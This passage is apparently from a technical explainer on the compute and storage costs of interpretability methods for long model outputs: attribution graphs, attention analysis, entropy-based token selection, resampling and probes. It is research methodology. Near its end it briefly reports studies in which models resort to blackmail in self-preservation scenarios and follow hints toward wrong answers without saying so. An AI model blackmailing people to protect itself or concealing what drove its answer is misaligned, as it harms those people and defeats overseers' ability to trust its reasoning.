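The pass skips the MLP weights, which are most of the model, because it treats MLP outputs as constants. In a model with Qwen3-8B's dimensions, it uses only attention's value and output matrices, about 0.75 billion of the 8.2 billion parameters. This makes $\alpha$ about $1.5 \times 10^9$ operations and $\beta$ about $1.5 \times 10^5$. The two parts are equal at roughly 10,000 tokens, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the length for short texts and approaches the cube for texts much longer than the example.

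The number of possible edges, $N^2 = k^2T^2$, grows with the square of both the length and the number of active features per token, so the choice of dictionary strongly affects it. The largest cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained averaged 88 active features per token over all layers for the 18-layer research model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The per-layer dictionary in the example has 2,304 active per token.

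The table compares the two cases at two bytes per entry of the edge matrix. The last column is for 2,304 features per token at the H100 speed used for encoding.

| Tokens | Nodes, 100 per token | Edge matrix | Nodes, 2,304 per token | Edge matrix | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 MB | 23,040 | 1.1 GB | 0.2 s |
| 100 | 10,000 | 200 MB | 230,400 | 106 GB | 18 s |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 20 GB | 2.3 million | 10.6 TB | 31 minutes |
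| 10,000 | 1 million | 2 TB | 23 million | 1.06 PB | 80 hours |

Both graphs are small at the length of the Dallas prompt. At 100 tokens, the matrix for the per-layer dictionary exceeds the memory of an H100. At 10,000 tokens, it takes up a petabyte, several times the space needed to store the active features of a million outputs of that length. With 235 active features per token, as in the Haiku dictionary, the matrix for 10,000 tokens would take up 11 TB.

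These sizes are for a full square matrix, and about three quarters of its entries are always zero. A feature can't affect earlier tokens, which halves the storage needed. It also can't affect its own layer or earlier layers, which roughly halves the storage again, to 0.5 TB and 260 TB. A program saves this space only if its storage layout leaves out the impossible edges. In some models, the first saving doesn't apply to all of the input. In Gemma 3, for example, image tokens can attend to later image tokens, so *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* adapts its graphs to include those connections.

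Almost all the remaining edges are non-zero, since the dot product of two dense vectors is rarely exactly zero. Sparse storage therefore helps only if the program drops weak edges. Keeping the 1,000 strongest sources for each target, at six bytes per edge, would reduce the example's matrix to 138 GB. But the edges into a target would no longer add up to its full input, and the graph could omit many weak sources whose combined effect is large.

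By comparison, the computation looks almost affordable. Eighty H100-hours is less than the theoretical cost of training the dictionary, and with 100 features per token the passes would take about three and a half hours. But these figures assume that the GPU always runs at half its peak speed, which is hard to achieve on a long text for two reasons:

- The frozen attention patterns have an entry for every pair of tokens in every head. For 36 layers of 32 heads, they take 230 GB as full matrices, or half that without the impossible pairs. The program has to recompute them during each pass or fetch them from slower memory.
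- GPUs are efficient when they handle many targets at once, but each target needs its own vector at every token. For a batch of 256 targets, these vectors take 21 GB for a single layer of the example, so long texts call for smaller batches.

### One complete graph for all output tokens

An analyst who wants to explain many output tokens doesn't need to build a complete graph for each. The edge between two features depends on the source's activation, the two features' vectors and the frozen parts of the model. It is the same whichever output token the analyst is explaining, and later tokens don't change it because attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones. The graph for a prediction at token 500 is therefore part of the graph for the whole text.

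Each prediction adds only its own output nodes and the edges into them. With ten candidate tokens at each position, the example output needs 100,000 more passes, less than half a percent of the total. One complete graph would therefore cover all 10,000 predictions, although it would still treat the generated tokens as fixed inputs.

Pruning has to be redone for each prediction, because a feature that is essential for predicting a digit at token 2,000 may have no influence on a word at token 9,000. The first step rescales the edges into each node to sum to 1, which doesn't depend on the output. The next step scores every node by its influence on the chosen output nodes, weighted by their probabilities. Ameisen and colleagues then keep the nodes that account for about 80% of this influence. They score each remaining edge by its strength times the influence of its target, and keep the edges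 that account for about 98% of the total score.

The formula for influence contains a matrix inverse, and the work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of the number of nodes. *CodeCircuit* calls this intractable for large feature spaces and describes ranking nodes by their attribution to the output in a single backward pass instead. Exact influence scores don't require the inverse, however. Since edges only run forwards, a program can start at the output and work back through the graph:

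$$I_s = \sum_t N_{ts}\, I_t$$

Here $I_s$ is the influence of source $s$ on the output, and $N_{ts}$ is the rescaled edge from $s$ to target $t$. Computing the influences takes one multiplication and one addition per edge. Reading the edges takes longer than the arithmetic. At 5 GB per second, reading 260 TB takes 14 hours, while reading 0.5 TB takes under two minutes. The program can score many outputs in one pass over the edges, so it makes sense to choose them all beforehand.

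Pruning discards most of what the backward passes computed. Ameisen and colleagues typically removed 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the edges, though they caution that the exact numbers are sensitive to prompt length. On one acronym prompt, raising the node threshold from the default 0.8 to 0.95 increased the graph from 55 nodes to 236. It also raised the completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph, from 0.70 to 0.87.

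If pruning removed only 90% of the nodes in the example graph, more than two million would remain. The share of nodes that matters for any single token is probably much smaller than 10%, but nobody seems to have measured it at this length. To avoid wasting computation on the other nodes, one can build the graph greedily from the output, computing edges only for the nodes that look most influential so far.

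### What researchers build in practice

The main open-source tool is circuit-tracer, which Hanna and colleagues tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It is built for models that fit on a single GPU. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. By default, a graph covers the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set already accounts for 95% of the probability.

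To save memory, the library keeps decoders on disk until it needs them. Decode Research now maintains the library, and its version history, *Releases*, also lists an option to load only the decoder rows in use. This option works best on short prompts, which use a small part of the dictionary. The example output has 23 million activations spread over 4.7 million features, so it could need a large share of the rows.

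Hanna and colleagues warn that the number of active features grows linearly with the input, which slows attribution and makes the graph's matrix prohibitively large. Their library can therefore limit how many feature nodes it computes edges for. The default limit is 7,500 nodes in a copy released as version 0.5.0 on the Python Package Index, but all nodes according to the instructions in another copy. For long texts, it is safer to check the main repository and set the limit explicitly, since the wrong default could exhaust the memory or silently drop most of the graph.

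A limit of 7,500 nodes keeps 0.75% of the million nodes in the cross-layer case and about 0.03% of the nodes in the per-layer case. The program chooses nodes by estimated influence, so they account for a larger share of the explanation than of the node count, but it is unclear how much larger for long texts.

With the limit, the number of passes no longer depends on the length of the text, so the main part of the computation grows linearly with length and the attention part grows with its square. For a token at the end of the example output, 7,500 passes would take about four minutes at the theoretical speed. The finished matrix, with 7,500 rows and columns, would take 113 MB. Memory during the computation is a bigger problem, because the program needs the edges from all possible sources to decide which node to add next. If it keeps them all, 7,500 rows take 15 GB with a million possible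 sources and 346 GB with 23 million.

Published examples of attribution graphs use inputs much shorter than a long model output. An example request to Neuronpedia's graph server limits the graph to 5,000 feature nodes for the prompt "1 2 " and produces a 2 MB file, while other graph files exceed 100 MB.

An attribution graph can take a long time to compute even for a short input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* reports 20 minutes on an H100 for a simple question about an image. The researchers used Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, and kept 48 active features for each token in each layer. The 256 image tokens alone had about 418,000 active features, and the program kept at most 7,500.

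Judging by the 20 minutes, the theoretical times seem very optimistic. For an input of about 300 tokens, the arithmetic would have taken well under a minute at half the H100's peak speed, even if each of the 7,500 passes had used all 4 billion parameters. Moving data and selecting nodes may explain much of the difference. If a complete graph of the example output also ran at least 30 times slower than calculated, it would take more than three months on one GPU instead of 80 hours. Better software could probably close some of this gap, since the arithmetic requires only a small part of that time.

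Researchers have mostly kept inputs short to limit the computation. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on 260 short text sequences, and say they chose this number because graphs take so much computation to generate. *CodeCircuit* analyses code line by line, using nearly 8,000 labelled lines of Python, Java and C++. It limits each prompt to 550 characters, which is perhaps 140 tokens, or about a seventieth of the example output. The paper gives the computation needed to build graphs as its main limitation, and suggests analysing only critical points in the code or approximating the derivatives with smaller matrices.

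Larger models haven't led to longer prompts. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which covers five Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as the largest feature-circuit study on open models to date. One of their prompts is "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the next word, and they helped it choose "an" over "a". A two-sentence prompt was enough to find this kind of planning, but it may not be enough to find plans that a model forms at the start of a derivation and carries out thousands of tokens later.

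### The extra cost of explaining attention

All of these calculations leave the attention patterns frozen. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for explaining the patterns themselves. A head at one token, the query position, gives a score to each token it could read from, the key positions. The score depends on the residual streams at both positions:

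$$S_{qp} = \mathbf{x}_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_p$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head, and $\mathbf{x}_q$ and $\mathbf{x}_p$ are the residual streams at the query and key positions. An SAE can rewrite each residual stream as a sum of active features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each combination of a query feature and a key feature:

$$S_{qp} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\, \mathbf{v}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{v}_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

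where $a_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the activation and decoder vector of a query feature, and $a_j$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are those of a key feature.

On the prompt about Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues used these terms to explain what the original graph had left out. The second "Aunt" attended to "Sally" partly because the heads attend to any name, and partly because they attend to names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only within the relevant heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, possibly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

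Ameisen and colleagues warned that this kind of analysis leads to a "quadratic explosion" in complexity. With 64 active SAE features at each position, plus the bias and error, a single score has $66^2 = 4{,}356$ terms. The example output has 50 million allowed pairs of tokens and 1,152 heads, so there are $5.8 \times 10^{10}$ scores and $2.5 \times 10^{14}$ terms. Storing them all would take about 500 TB, nearly twice as much as storing the edges of the complete graph. Computing the terms for one head and one pair of tokens is trivial by comparison, so the method is practical if the analyst already knows which heads and tokens to examine.

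Finding which heads carry an edge between distant layers is difficult in a graph built from transcoders, because the edge is a sum over all the paths between the two layers. At each layer in between, a path can go through any of the heads or stay in the residual stream. With 32 heads per layer and ten such layers, there are $33^{10}$ paths, or about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$, not counting the different tokens they could pass through. A backward pass computes their sum efficiently because it adds up the contributions at each layer as it goes. Splitting that sum into separate paths would mean handling each path individually, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

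Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and computing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one attention layer, so they can calculate each head's contribution to it, which they call a head loading. For the example output, these edges would take about 14 TB, far less than 260 TB. Storing a loading for each of the 32 heads on every edge would raise the total to more than 450 TB.

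The SAEs also reduce accuracy. The edges now pass through the model's real MLPs, which aren't linear, so the edges may hold only for the exact text under study. The researchers tried two alternatives that used dictionaries for the attention layers, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

Neuronpedia now hosts a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that includes attention in its graphs. The tool lists only the strongest individual contributors and query-key pairs behind an attention score. This is a sensible way to keep the display readable, but it can hide many small terms whose combined effect matters.

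Even a full list of terms explains only a head's score for one token. The model converts the scores for all available tokens into proportions that sum to 1, so each token's proportion also depends on the other scores. To explain why a head read from a particular token, an analyst may also need to know why the others scored lower, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important cases. The Aunt Sally prompt has fewer than twenty other tokens to consider, while a head near the end of the example output has almost 10,000, some of which may be repetitions of the same name or number. Which repetition a head reads from can depend on position. Many models, including Qwen3, include position in the attention calculation itself, so a list of residual-stream features doesn't show its effect.

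## Choosing which tokens to analyse

A complete graph of the example output would take 80 GPU-hours in theory and perhaps months in practice, so an analyst who wants graphs has to pick a few of the 10,000 tokens. Picking tokens saves much less for an analyst who only wants to list features. The model still has to process the whole text, because its activations at token 9,000 depend on everything before it. Encoding one token in twenty saves less than a second on a single output. Over a million outputs, it cuts the encoding from 215 GPU-hours to 11 and the stored features from 138 TB to 7 TB, but the forward passes still take 107 hours.

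The table lists the main ways to choose tokens. Its last column refers to four questions an analyst might ask: which concepts appear and when, which passage led to a later one, why the model wrote a given token, and whether anything rare or unexpected happened.

| Way of choosing | What it selects in the example | Extra cost | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 500 tokens | none | which concepts appear, if they are common |
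| One random token per sentence | 500 tokens | none | the same, with rough timing |
| Last token of each sentence | 500 tokens | none | concepts that the model holds at the end of a sentence |
| High next-token entropy | about 2,000 tokens | none if saved during generation, otherwise 0.4 s | candidates for "why this token?" |
| A chosen feature or probe | depends on the threshold | well under a second, plus labels to train a probe | timing of a known concept, candidates for "why this token?", audits for known concerns |
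| Attention between sentences | a ranking of sentences | one forward pass to a few minutes | which passage led to a later one |
| Resampling | a ranking of sentences | 250 million generated tokens | which passage led to a later one or to the answer |

### What a random sample misses

If a feature is active at $m$ tokens and the analyst samples a fraction $f$ of the output at random, the chance of catching at least one of them is

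$$P = 1 - (1-f)^m$$

If a feature is active at 5 of the 10,000 tokens, a random 5% sample has a chance of $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, of including at least one of them. Taking one random token from each sentence also selects 500 tokens and does about as well. If all five active tokens lie in the same 20-token sentence, the chance is 5 in 20, or 25%. A block of 500 consecutive tokens has only about a 5% chance of overlapping a cluster of five. The analyst would have to sample 45% of the output to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of five scattered tokens.

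If a feature is inactive at all 500 sampled tokens, the 95% confidence bound still allows it to be active at up to 58 tokens in the full output. Encoding every token takes only 0.8 seconds, so an auditor should do that instead of sampling.

Small samples are much better suited to estimating how common a frequent feature is. Suppose a feature is active at 2,000 of the 10,000 tokens. A random sample of 500 will contain about 100 active tokens, which puts the feature's frequency at 20%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. The margin depends mainly on sample size, so 500 tokens drawn at random from a million outputs would estimate the frequency in the whole collection almost as precisely.

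Tokens from the same sentence tend to activate the same features, so a sample of whole sentences is less informative than the same number of independent tokens. If each sentence has 20 tokens and the correlation between tokens in a sentence is $\rho$, then $n$ tokens sampled as whole sentences give about as much information as $n/(1+19\rho)$ independent tokens. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 500 tokens in 25 sentences are equivalent to about 104 independent tokens. Taking one token from each sentence mostly avoids this loss.

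The last token of a sentence gives a usable summary of it, because attention there can draw on the whole sentence, but pooling all the tokens keeps more information. For example, a feature that responds to digits may never be active on a full stop. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise important reasoning steps. Probes that read only the first, middle or last token of a step were less accurate than one that used the average over all its tokens and layers.

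### High-entropy tokens

The entropy of the model's next-token distribution measures how undecided the model is before it writes a token:

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

Here $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of vocabulary entry $j$ at position $t$. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and no others are possible. The same word can have high entropy in one place and low entropy in another.

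*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half had entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672, which is close to the entropy of a coin flip. The tokens with the highest average entropy were often words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". Those with the lowest included word endings and pieces of mathematical expressions.

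They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. Lowering it only at high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at the others. They also trained models by reinforcement learning, updating them only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. This matched ordinary training for an 8-billion-parameter model and beat it by 11 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Training on the other 80% worked much worse.

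These experiments show that high-entropy tokens are useful places to explore or train, but later work gives reasons to doubt that they also explain a finished output. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most tokens that state a plan have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens state a plan. Many of the rest only reflect a choice of phrasing. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also divides high-entropy tokens by how widely the model spreads its attention. Words such as "Maybe" and "Wait" tend to come with concentrated attention, while formula fragments such as "sqrt" and "theta" come with diffuse attention.

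*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) attributes the problem to one distribution mixing several choices. Probability may be split between two connectives even though the content that follows is nearly settled. In the middle of a calculation, the content itself may be uncertain. Total entropy doesn't distinguish these cases.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) is the most direct test of using entropy to select text. Candussio and colleagues kept between 1% and 90% of the written reasoning from six models and had the models answer mathematics questions, logic puzzles and science questions from what was left. Neither high-entropy nor low-entropy sentences reliably did better than sentences chosen at random. With half or more of its reasoning removed, one model kept 78–90% of its original accuracy on the 2025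 AIME using random sentences, 60–89% using high-entropy sentences and 40–79% using low-entropy ones.

Low-entropy tokens, unlike sentences, did appear to help in mathematics, apparently because many of them are digits. To check this, Candussio and colleagues also copied the original activations into the retained tokens, so that each still carried information from the full text. On the 2025 AIME, the models then needed only 9% of the reasoning to reach 90% of their original accuracy when the retained tokens were numbers, compared with 32% for random tokens and 78% for high-entropy tokens. Newlines and sentence ends did far worse than random tokens, which is another reason not to rely on a sentence's last token. However, the test measures whether a model can answer from the retained tokens, and a token that doesn't help with that could still mark the point where the model changed course.

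Choosing tokens by entropy requires little I/O or arithmetic for a single output, because entropy is one number per token and many servers can save it during generation. But the top 20% of the example output is still 2,000 tokens, and building a graph limited to 7,500 nodes for each of them would take about two days, even at the theoretical speed.

Entropy can also miss the token an analyst is looking for. Suppose a model gives the correct digit a probability of 98% and a wrong digit 2%, and the sampler picks the wrong one. The entropy is only 0.10 nats, so a filter for high entropy would skip this mistake. The surprisal of the chosen token, $-\log p$, is 3.9 nats, so it would rank near the top of a list sorted by surprisal. An analyst looking for mistakes should use both measures, since both use probabilities the model has already computed. Neither will help find a wrong token that the model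 was confident in.

### Finding important sentences by resampling

Resampling measures importance by letting the model write the rest of the output again. *Thought Anchors* applies it to ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25–75% of the time. The researchers took one correct and one incorrect response to each problem, with an average of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens per response. The importance of a sentence $S_i$ is the difference between the final answers $A$ of 100 continuations that keep it and the answers $A'$ of those that replace it with a sentence $T_i$ of different meaning, as judged by a model that compares sentences:

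$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the distributions are identical. The continuations that keep $S_i$ also serve as the ones that remove the next sentence, so each sentence needs only 100 new continuations.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was on course to answer 20, four for each digit, but the correct answer is 19 because the first digit starts with a zero in binary. Sentence 13 suggested converting the number to decimal instead, and the chance of a correct answer rose sharply. A method that uses less compute, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, did not detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model had chosen a better approach but had not yet carried it out.

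In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) used resampling on a larger scale to find how many steps matter. They gave small Qwen3 models 180 mathematics problems, generated ten responses to each and reran every step 50 times. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability of the original final answer by more than 0.1. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, only 1.8% of steps were consequential with extended reasoning mode off, and even fewer with it on. At 1.8%, the example output would have nine consequential sentences.

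Their results also show why reading the text is a poor way to find such steps. In one response, the model twice suspected an error in its own work, in similar words. One had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues also asked language models to pick out the consequential steps, and the models did only slightly better than chance.

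A different definition of importance gives a much higher count. Nikankin and colleagues cut each response off once it had enough reasoning to produce the answer, then removed steps one by one for as long as the model could still reach the correct answer. They had to keep 18–31% of the steps in the shortened responses. A step can be necessary in this sense without being consequential in the sense of Du and colleagues. If the model would always have computed a certain sum at some point, writing the sum doesn't change the probability of the final answer, but the answer still depends on it.

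Resampling can also find nothing because the outcome was never in doubt. With extended reasoning on, 61% of the small Qwen3 model's responses were, at every step, more likely than not to end correctly, compared with 24% with extended reasoning off. An analyst should check that the answers vary before resampling every sentence.

Some influences on a model's answer are spread across several sentences. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and collected 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginnings of these responses into prompts without the hint and let the model continue. The longer the copied part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Analysing only the most important sentence would have missed most of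 the effect.

A model may also repeat a removed idea a few sentences later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. In scenarios where models resort to blackmail, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that formed a plan mattered more. Ordinary resampling had shown little difference between types of sentence.

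It is still unclear whether graphs of long texts would depend on a few token positions or on many, a question Lindsey and colleagues list as open in the Neuronpedia overview. The resampling results suggest that few sentences change the outcome, but Candussio and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the information needed for the answer is spread throughout the reasoning. If both are right, analysing a few well-chosen tokens could show where the output changed direction, but not everything the model used to reach its answer.

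### The price of resampling

In the example, a continuation starts halfway through the output on average and has 5,000 tokens left to write. Resampling every sentence 100 times therefore takes

$$500 \times 100 \times 5{,}000 = 250 \text{ million generated tokens}$$

An H100 running at half its peak speed would take a little over two hours to do the multiplications by the model's weights. Generation is slower because each continuation needs memory for its attention data, about 1.1 GB at 7,500 tokens for a model like Qwen3-8B. Around 55 continuations fit on the GPU beside the model, and reading this data for each new token limits the speed to roughly 2,100 tokens per second. The whole experiment would then take about 33 hours. Software that stores the shared beginning of the text only once could make it considerably faster.

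Even 100 reruns can detect only large effects. With $n$ reruns on each side, the smallest change in probability that a standard test would find 80% of the time is about

$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the original probability. At $p = 0.5$, the worst case, this is 0.28 for 50 reruns and 0.20 for 100. Detecting a change of 0.1 takes 392 reruns, which would bring the example to 980 million tokens. Testing 500 sentences separately at the usual 5% level would also produce about 25 false alarms if no sentence mattered.

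Du and colleagues avoid much of this computation by combining neighbouring steps. They assume that the probability of the final answer stays level for a while and then jumps, and they use an algorithm to find the jumps. A level stretch of 25 steps with 50 reruns each provides 1,250 reruns, enough to detect a change of 0.1 at its edge. The method handles gradual changes poorly. In simulations where the probability rose steadily over five steps, it wrongly attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time.

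Another design spreads the reruns over many outputs. Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. They generated 500 responses for each version of the application, reran each sentence only once and grouped similar sentences together. This shows which kinds of sentence affect the decision, such as remarks that the applicant is overqualified. The method doesn't explain any single response, and it would take 1.25 billion tokens for outputs as long as the example.

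### Attention as a cheaper substitute

*Thought Anchors* also tests two attention-based measures that need less compute. The simpler one uses "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. To find them, a program averages each head's attention within each pair of sentences and selects the heads with the most uneven attention. It then scores each sentence by how much attention it receives from later sentences through those heads. This takes one forward pass. The averages for the example output would fill about 0.6 GB, compared with 230 GB for the full attention patterns.

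The other measure, attention suppression, blocks all attention to one sentence and records how much the predictions in each later sentence change. It needs a separate pass for every sentence, but the model only processes existing text. In the example, the model processes 2.5 million tokens in a minute or two, a hundredth of the number it must generate for resampling.

Receiver-head scores and attention suppression both agree only weakly with resampling. The rank correlation was 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for attention suppression, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. If receiver-head and resampling scores followed a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.22, the top 20% of sentences by receiver-head score would include about a third of the top 10% by resampling, compared with a fifth for a random choice. Noise in the resampling scores probably hides some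 of the agreement. The measures also differ because attention suppression is meant to capture direct effects, while resampling includes indirect ones.

Each measure has its own biases. Receiver-head scores depend on a sentence's position, because later sentences share attention with more text but are also closer to the sentences that might attend to them. Attention suppression creates conditions that were absent from training. It also removes only one sentence at a time, so if two sentences state the same number, blocking either one may change very little. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* addresses this limitation by using combinations of removals. Length can also distort scores. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) measured the effect of removing 13,737 spans of reasoning and found that longer spans tended to have higher importance.

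Attention measures are therefore better for suggesting links between passages than for ruling them out. An analyst with a particular pair of sentences in mind can check the link between them by resampling from one place, which takes 100 to 200 continuations instead of 50,000.

### Searching in two stages

The methods that need little compute are most useful as a first stage. The analyst runs one of them over the whole output, flags a small part, and applies the compute-intensive method only to that part. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* chooses tokens for its graphs this way. It discards tokens with very low entropy, scores the rest by how much the outcome depends on them, and builds graphs where the combined score is high.

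If the analyst knows what to look for, such as signs of doubt, a feature can be used to flag tokens. With a JumpReLU dictionary, checking one feature takes a single dot product per token. With a Top-k dictionary, the program has to encode the whole layer to see whether the feature is among the strongest, which takes about 0.02 seconds for the example output. Since a concept rarely corresponds to a single feature, it is safer to flag tokens where any of several related features is active, and to set the threshold low. The second stage can remove false alarms but can't recover a token the first stage missed.

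Probes can find properties that no single feature captures. Nikankin and colleagues' probes distinguished necessary steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, while a strong language model reading the text got at most 60%. The probes used only activations from the step itself, so they could run while the model was still writing. The tests covered only mathematics, used equal numbers of both kinds of step and left out ambiguous steps, so accuracy on an ordinary output would probably be lower.

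Even a good probe produces many false alarms when consequential sentences are rare. If 9 of the 500 sentences are consequential and a probe classifies 80% of both kinds correctly, it would flag about 7 of the 9, along with 98 others. Resampling only those 105 sentences would take 53 million tokens instead of 250 million, but would miss about two consequential sentences.

The analyst can also resample in two stages, first rerunning every twentieth sentence 100 times, which takes 12.5 million tokens, and then testing the sentences in between only where the distribution of answers has changed. If it changed in three of the intervals, the total would be 41 million tokens. This method finds lasting changes but misses an error that the model corrects before the next resampled sentence.

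For an open-ended audit, the first stage could encode the whole output and flag features that are rarely active in a reference collection of ordinary outputs. This will flag unusual subject matter as easily as unusual behaviour, so someone still has to review the flagged features.

The analyst should also send a random sample of unflagged text to the second stage, to see what the first stage misses. In the probe example, if resampling 60 of the 395 unflagged sentences found nothing, up to 18 of the 395 could still be important, so a small check can expose a bad filter but can't prove that a filter is good. The random sample is also needed to estimate how common something is in the whole output. Because flagged sentences are unrepresentative by design, each sentence must be weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a flagged sentence counts once and each of the 60 random picks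 counts for about 6.6 sentences.

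## Combining features over sentences and reasoning steps

Selecting tokens leaves most of an output unexamined. Combining tokens keeps something from each of them, and gives the analyst 500 sentences to look through instead of 10,000 tokens. Papers describe three procedures in similar words, although they can give different results for the same sentence:

- Encode, then pool. The program encodes every token with an ordinary dictionary and then combines each feature's values over the sentence.
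- Average, then encode. The program averages the activations over the sentence and encodes the average once, with the same dictionary.
- Train a span dictionary. Researchers train a new dictionary on whole sentences, chunks or reasoning steps.

### Why the order of operations matters

Let $S$ be a span of $|S|$ tokens with activations $\mathbf{h}_t$. Encoding first gives feature $j$ a value $z_{t,j}$ at every token, which the program can pool as a maximum, a mean or a count:

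$$\max_{t \in S} z_{t,j}, \qquad \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} z_{t,j}, \qquad \#\{t \in S : z_{t,j} > 0\}$$

Averaging first gives a single set of values for the whole span:

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \mathbf{h}_t, \qquad \mathbf{z}_S = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,\bar{\mathbf{h}}_S + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

Most span dictionaries use this second pair of equations too, but with new weights that researchers have trained to reconstruct $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_S$.

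Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1. In a 20-token sentence, its pre-activation (its value before $f$ is applied) is 6 at one token and −0.5 at the other 19.

| Procedure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encode, then take the maximum | largest of 6 and nineteen zeros | 6 |
| Encode, then take the mean | 6 / 20 | 0.3 |
| Encode, then count | one active token | 1 |
| Average, then encode | (6 − 9.5) / 20 = −0.175, below the threshold | 0 |

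The feature is zero in the last row because everything in the encoder before $f$ is linear, so averaging the activations also averages the pre-activations. The negative pre-activations, which $f$ would have set to zero at each token, outweigh the positive one. To be active after averaging, the feature would need a pre-activation of 6 at five of the 20 tokens, or of more than 29.5 at one.

Averaging activations before encoding therefore favours features that stay active across many tokens, and can even find some that encoding first misses. In a Top-k dictionary, a feature with a pre-activation of 0.9 at every token may never be among the 64 strongest, because each token has its own strong features. Averaging shrinks those brief features, so the lasting one can be among the 64 strongest.

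### Compute and storage for the example

Encoding every token of the example output takes 0.8 seconds, and pooling afterwards adds little. Averaging before encoding cuts the encoding to $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations, or 0.04 seconds, but the model still takes 0.4 seconds to process the text, so the total falls from 1.2 seconds to 0.44.

Averaging first also reduces storage by a factor of 20. With 64 active features for each sentence and layer, the file has 1.15 million entries and takes up 6.9 MB, compared with 138 MB for storing the features of every token.

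Encoding first doesn't save nearly as much, because a pooled sentence contains every feature that was active at any of its tokens. In one layer, 20 tokens have 1,280 active values between them. If a feature that appears in a sentence is active at $r$ of its tokens on average, the number of features left after pooling is

$$U = \frac{20 \times 64}{r} = \frac{1{,}280}{r}$$

| Average number of active tokens, $r$ | Features per sentence and layer | Storage for the output |
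|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280 | 138 MB |
| 2 | 640 | 69 MB |
| 3 | 427 | 46 MB |
| 5 | 256 | 28 MB |
| 20 | 64 | 6.9 MB |

The full twentyfold saving requires every feature to be active at every token of its sentence. Many features respond to particular words, so the upper rows are probably more realistic. An analyst can measure $r$ by dividing the number of active features before pooling by the number after.

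A pooled file can hold more than one value per feature. The index, maximum, mean, count and position of the first active token fit in 10 bytes, so the file takes up 77 MB at $r = 3$. It is larger than the original file if $r$ is below about 1.7.

For a single output, it makes sense to keep the features of every token, which take 138 MB, and pool them when needed. The savings matter more for a million outputs, where averaging activations before encoding them reduces encoding and storage by as much as encoding only one token in twenty. Saving the averaged activations, to try other dictionaries later, takes 147 MB per output, about as much as saving every token's features.

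A span dictionary of the same size takes as much compute to run as averaging first, but it also has to be trained. A billion tokens contain 50 million sentences of 20 tokens. Training on one average per sentence takes about 6 H100-hours by the six-operations rule, compared with 130 for training on every token. Running the model over the billion tokens to get the averages takes another 9 H100-hours.

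### Ordinary dictionaries and averaged activations

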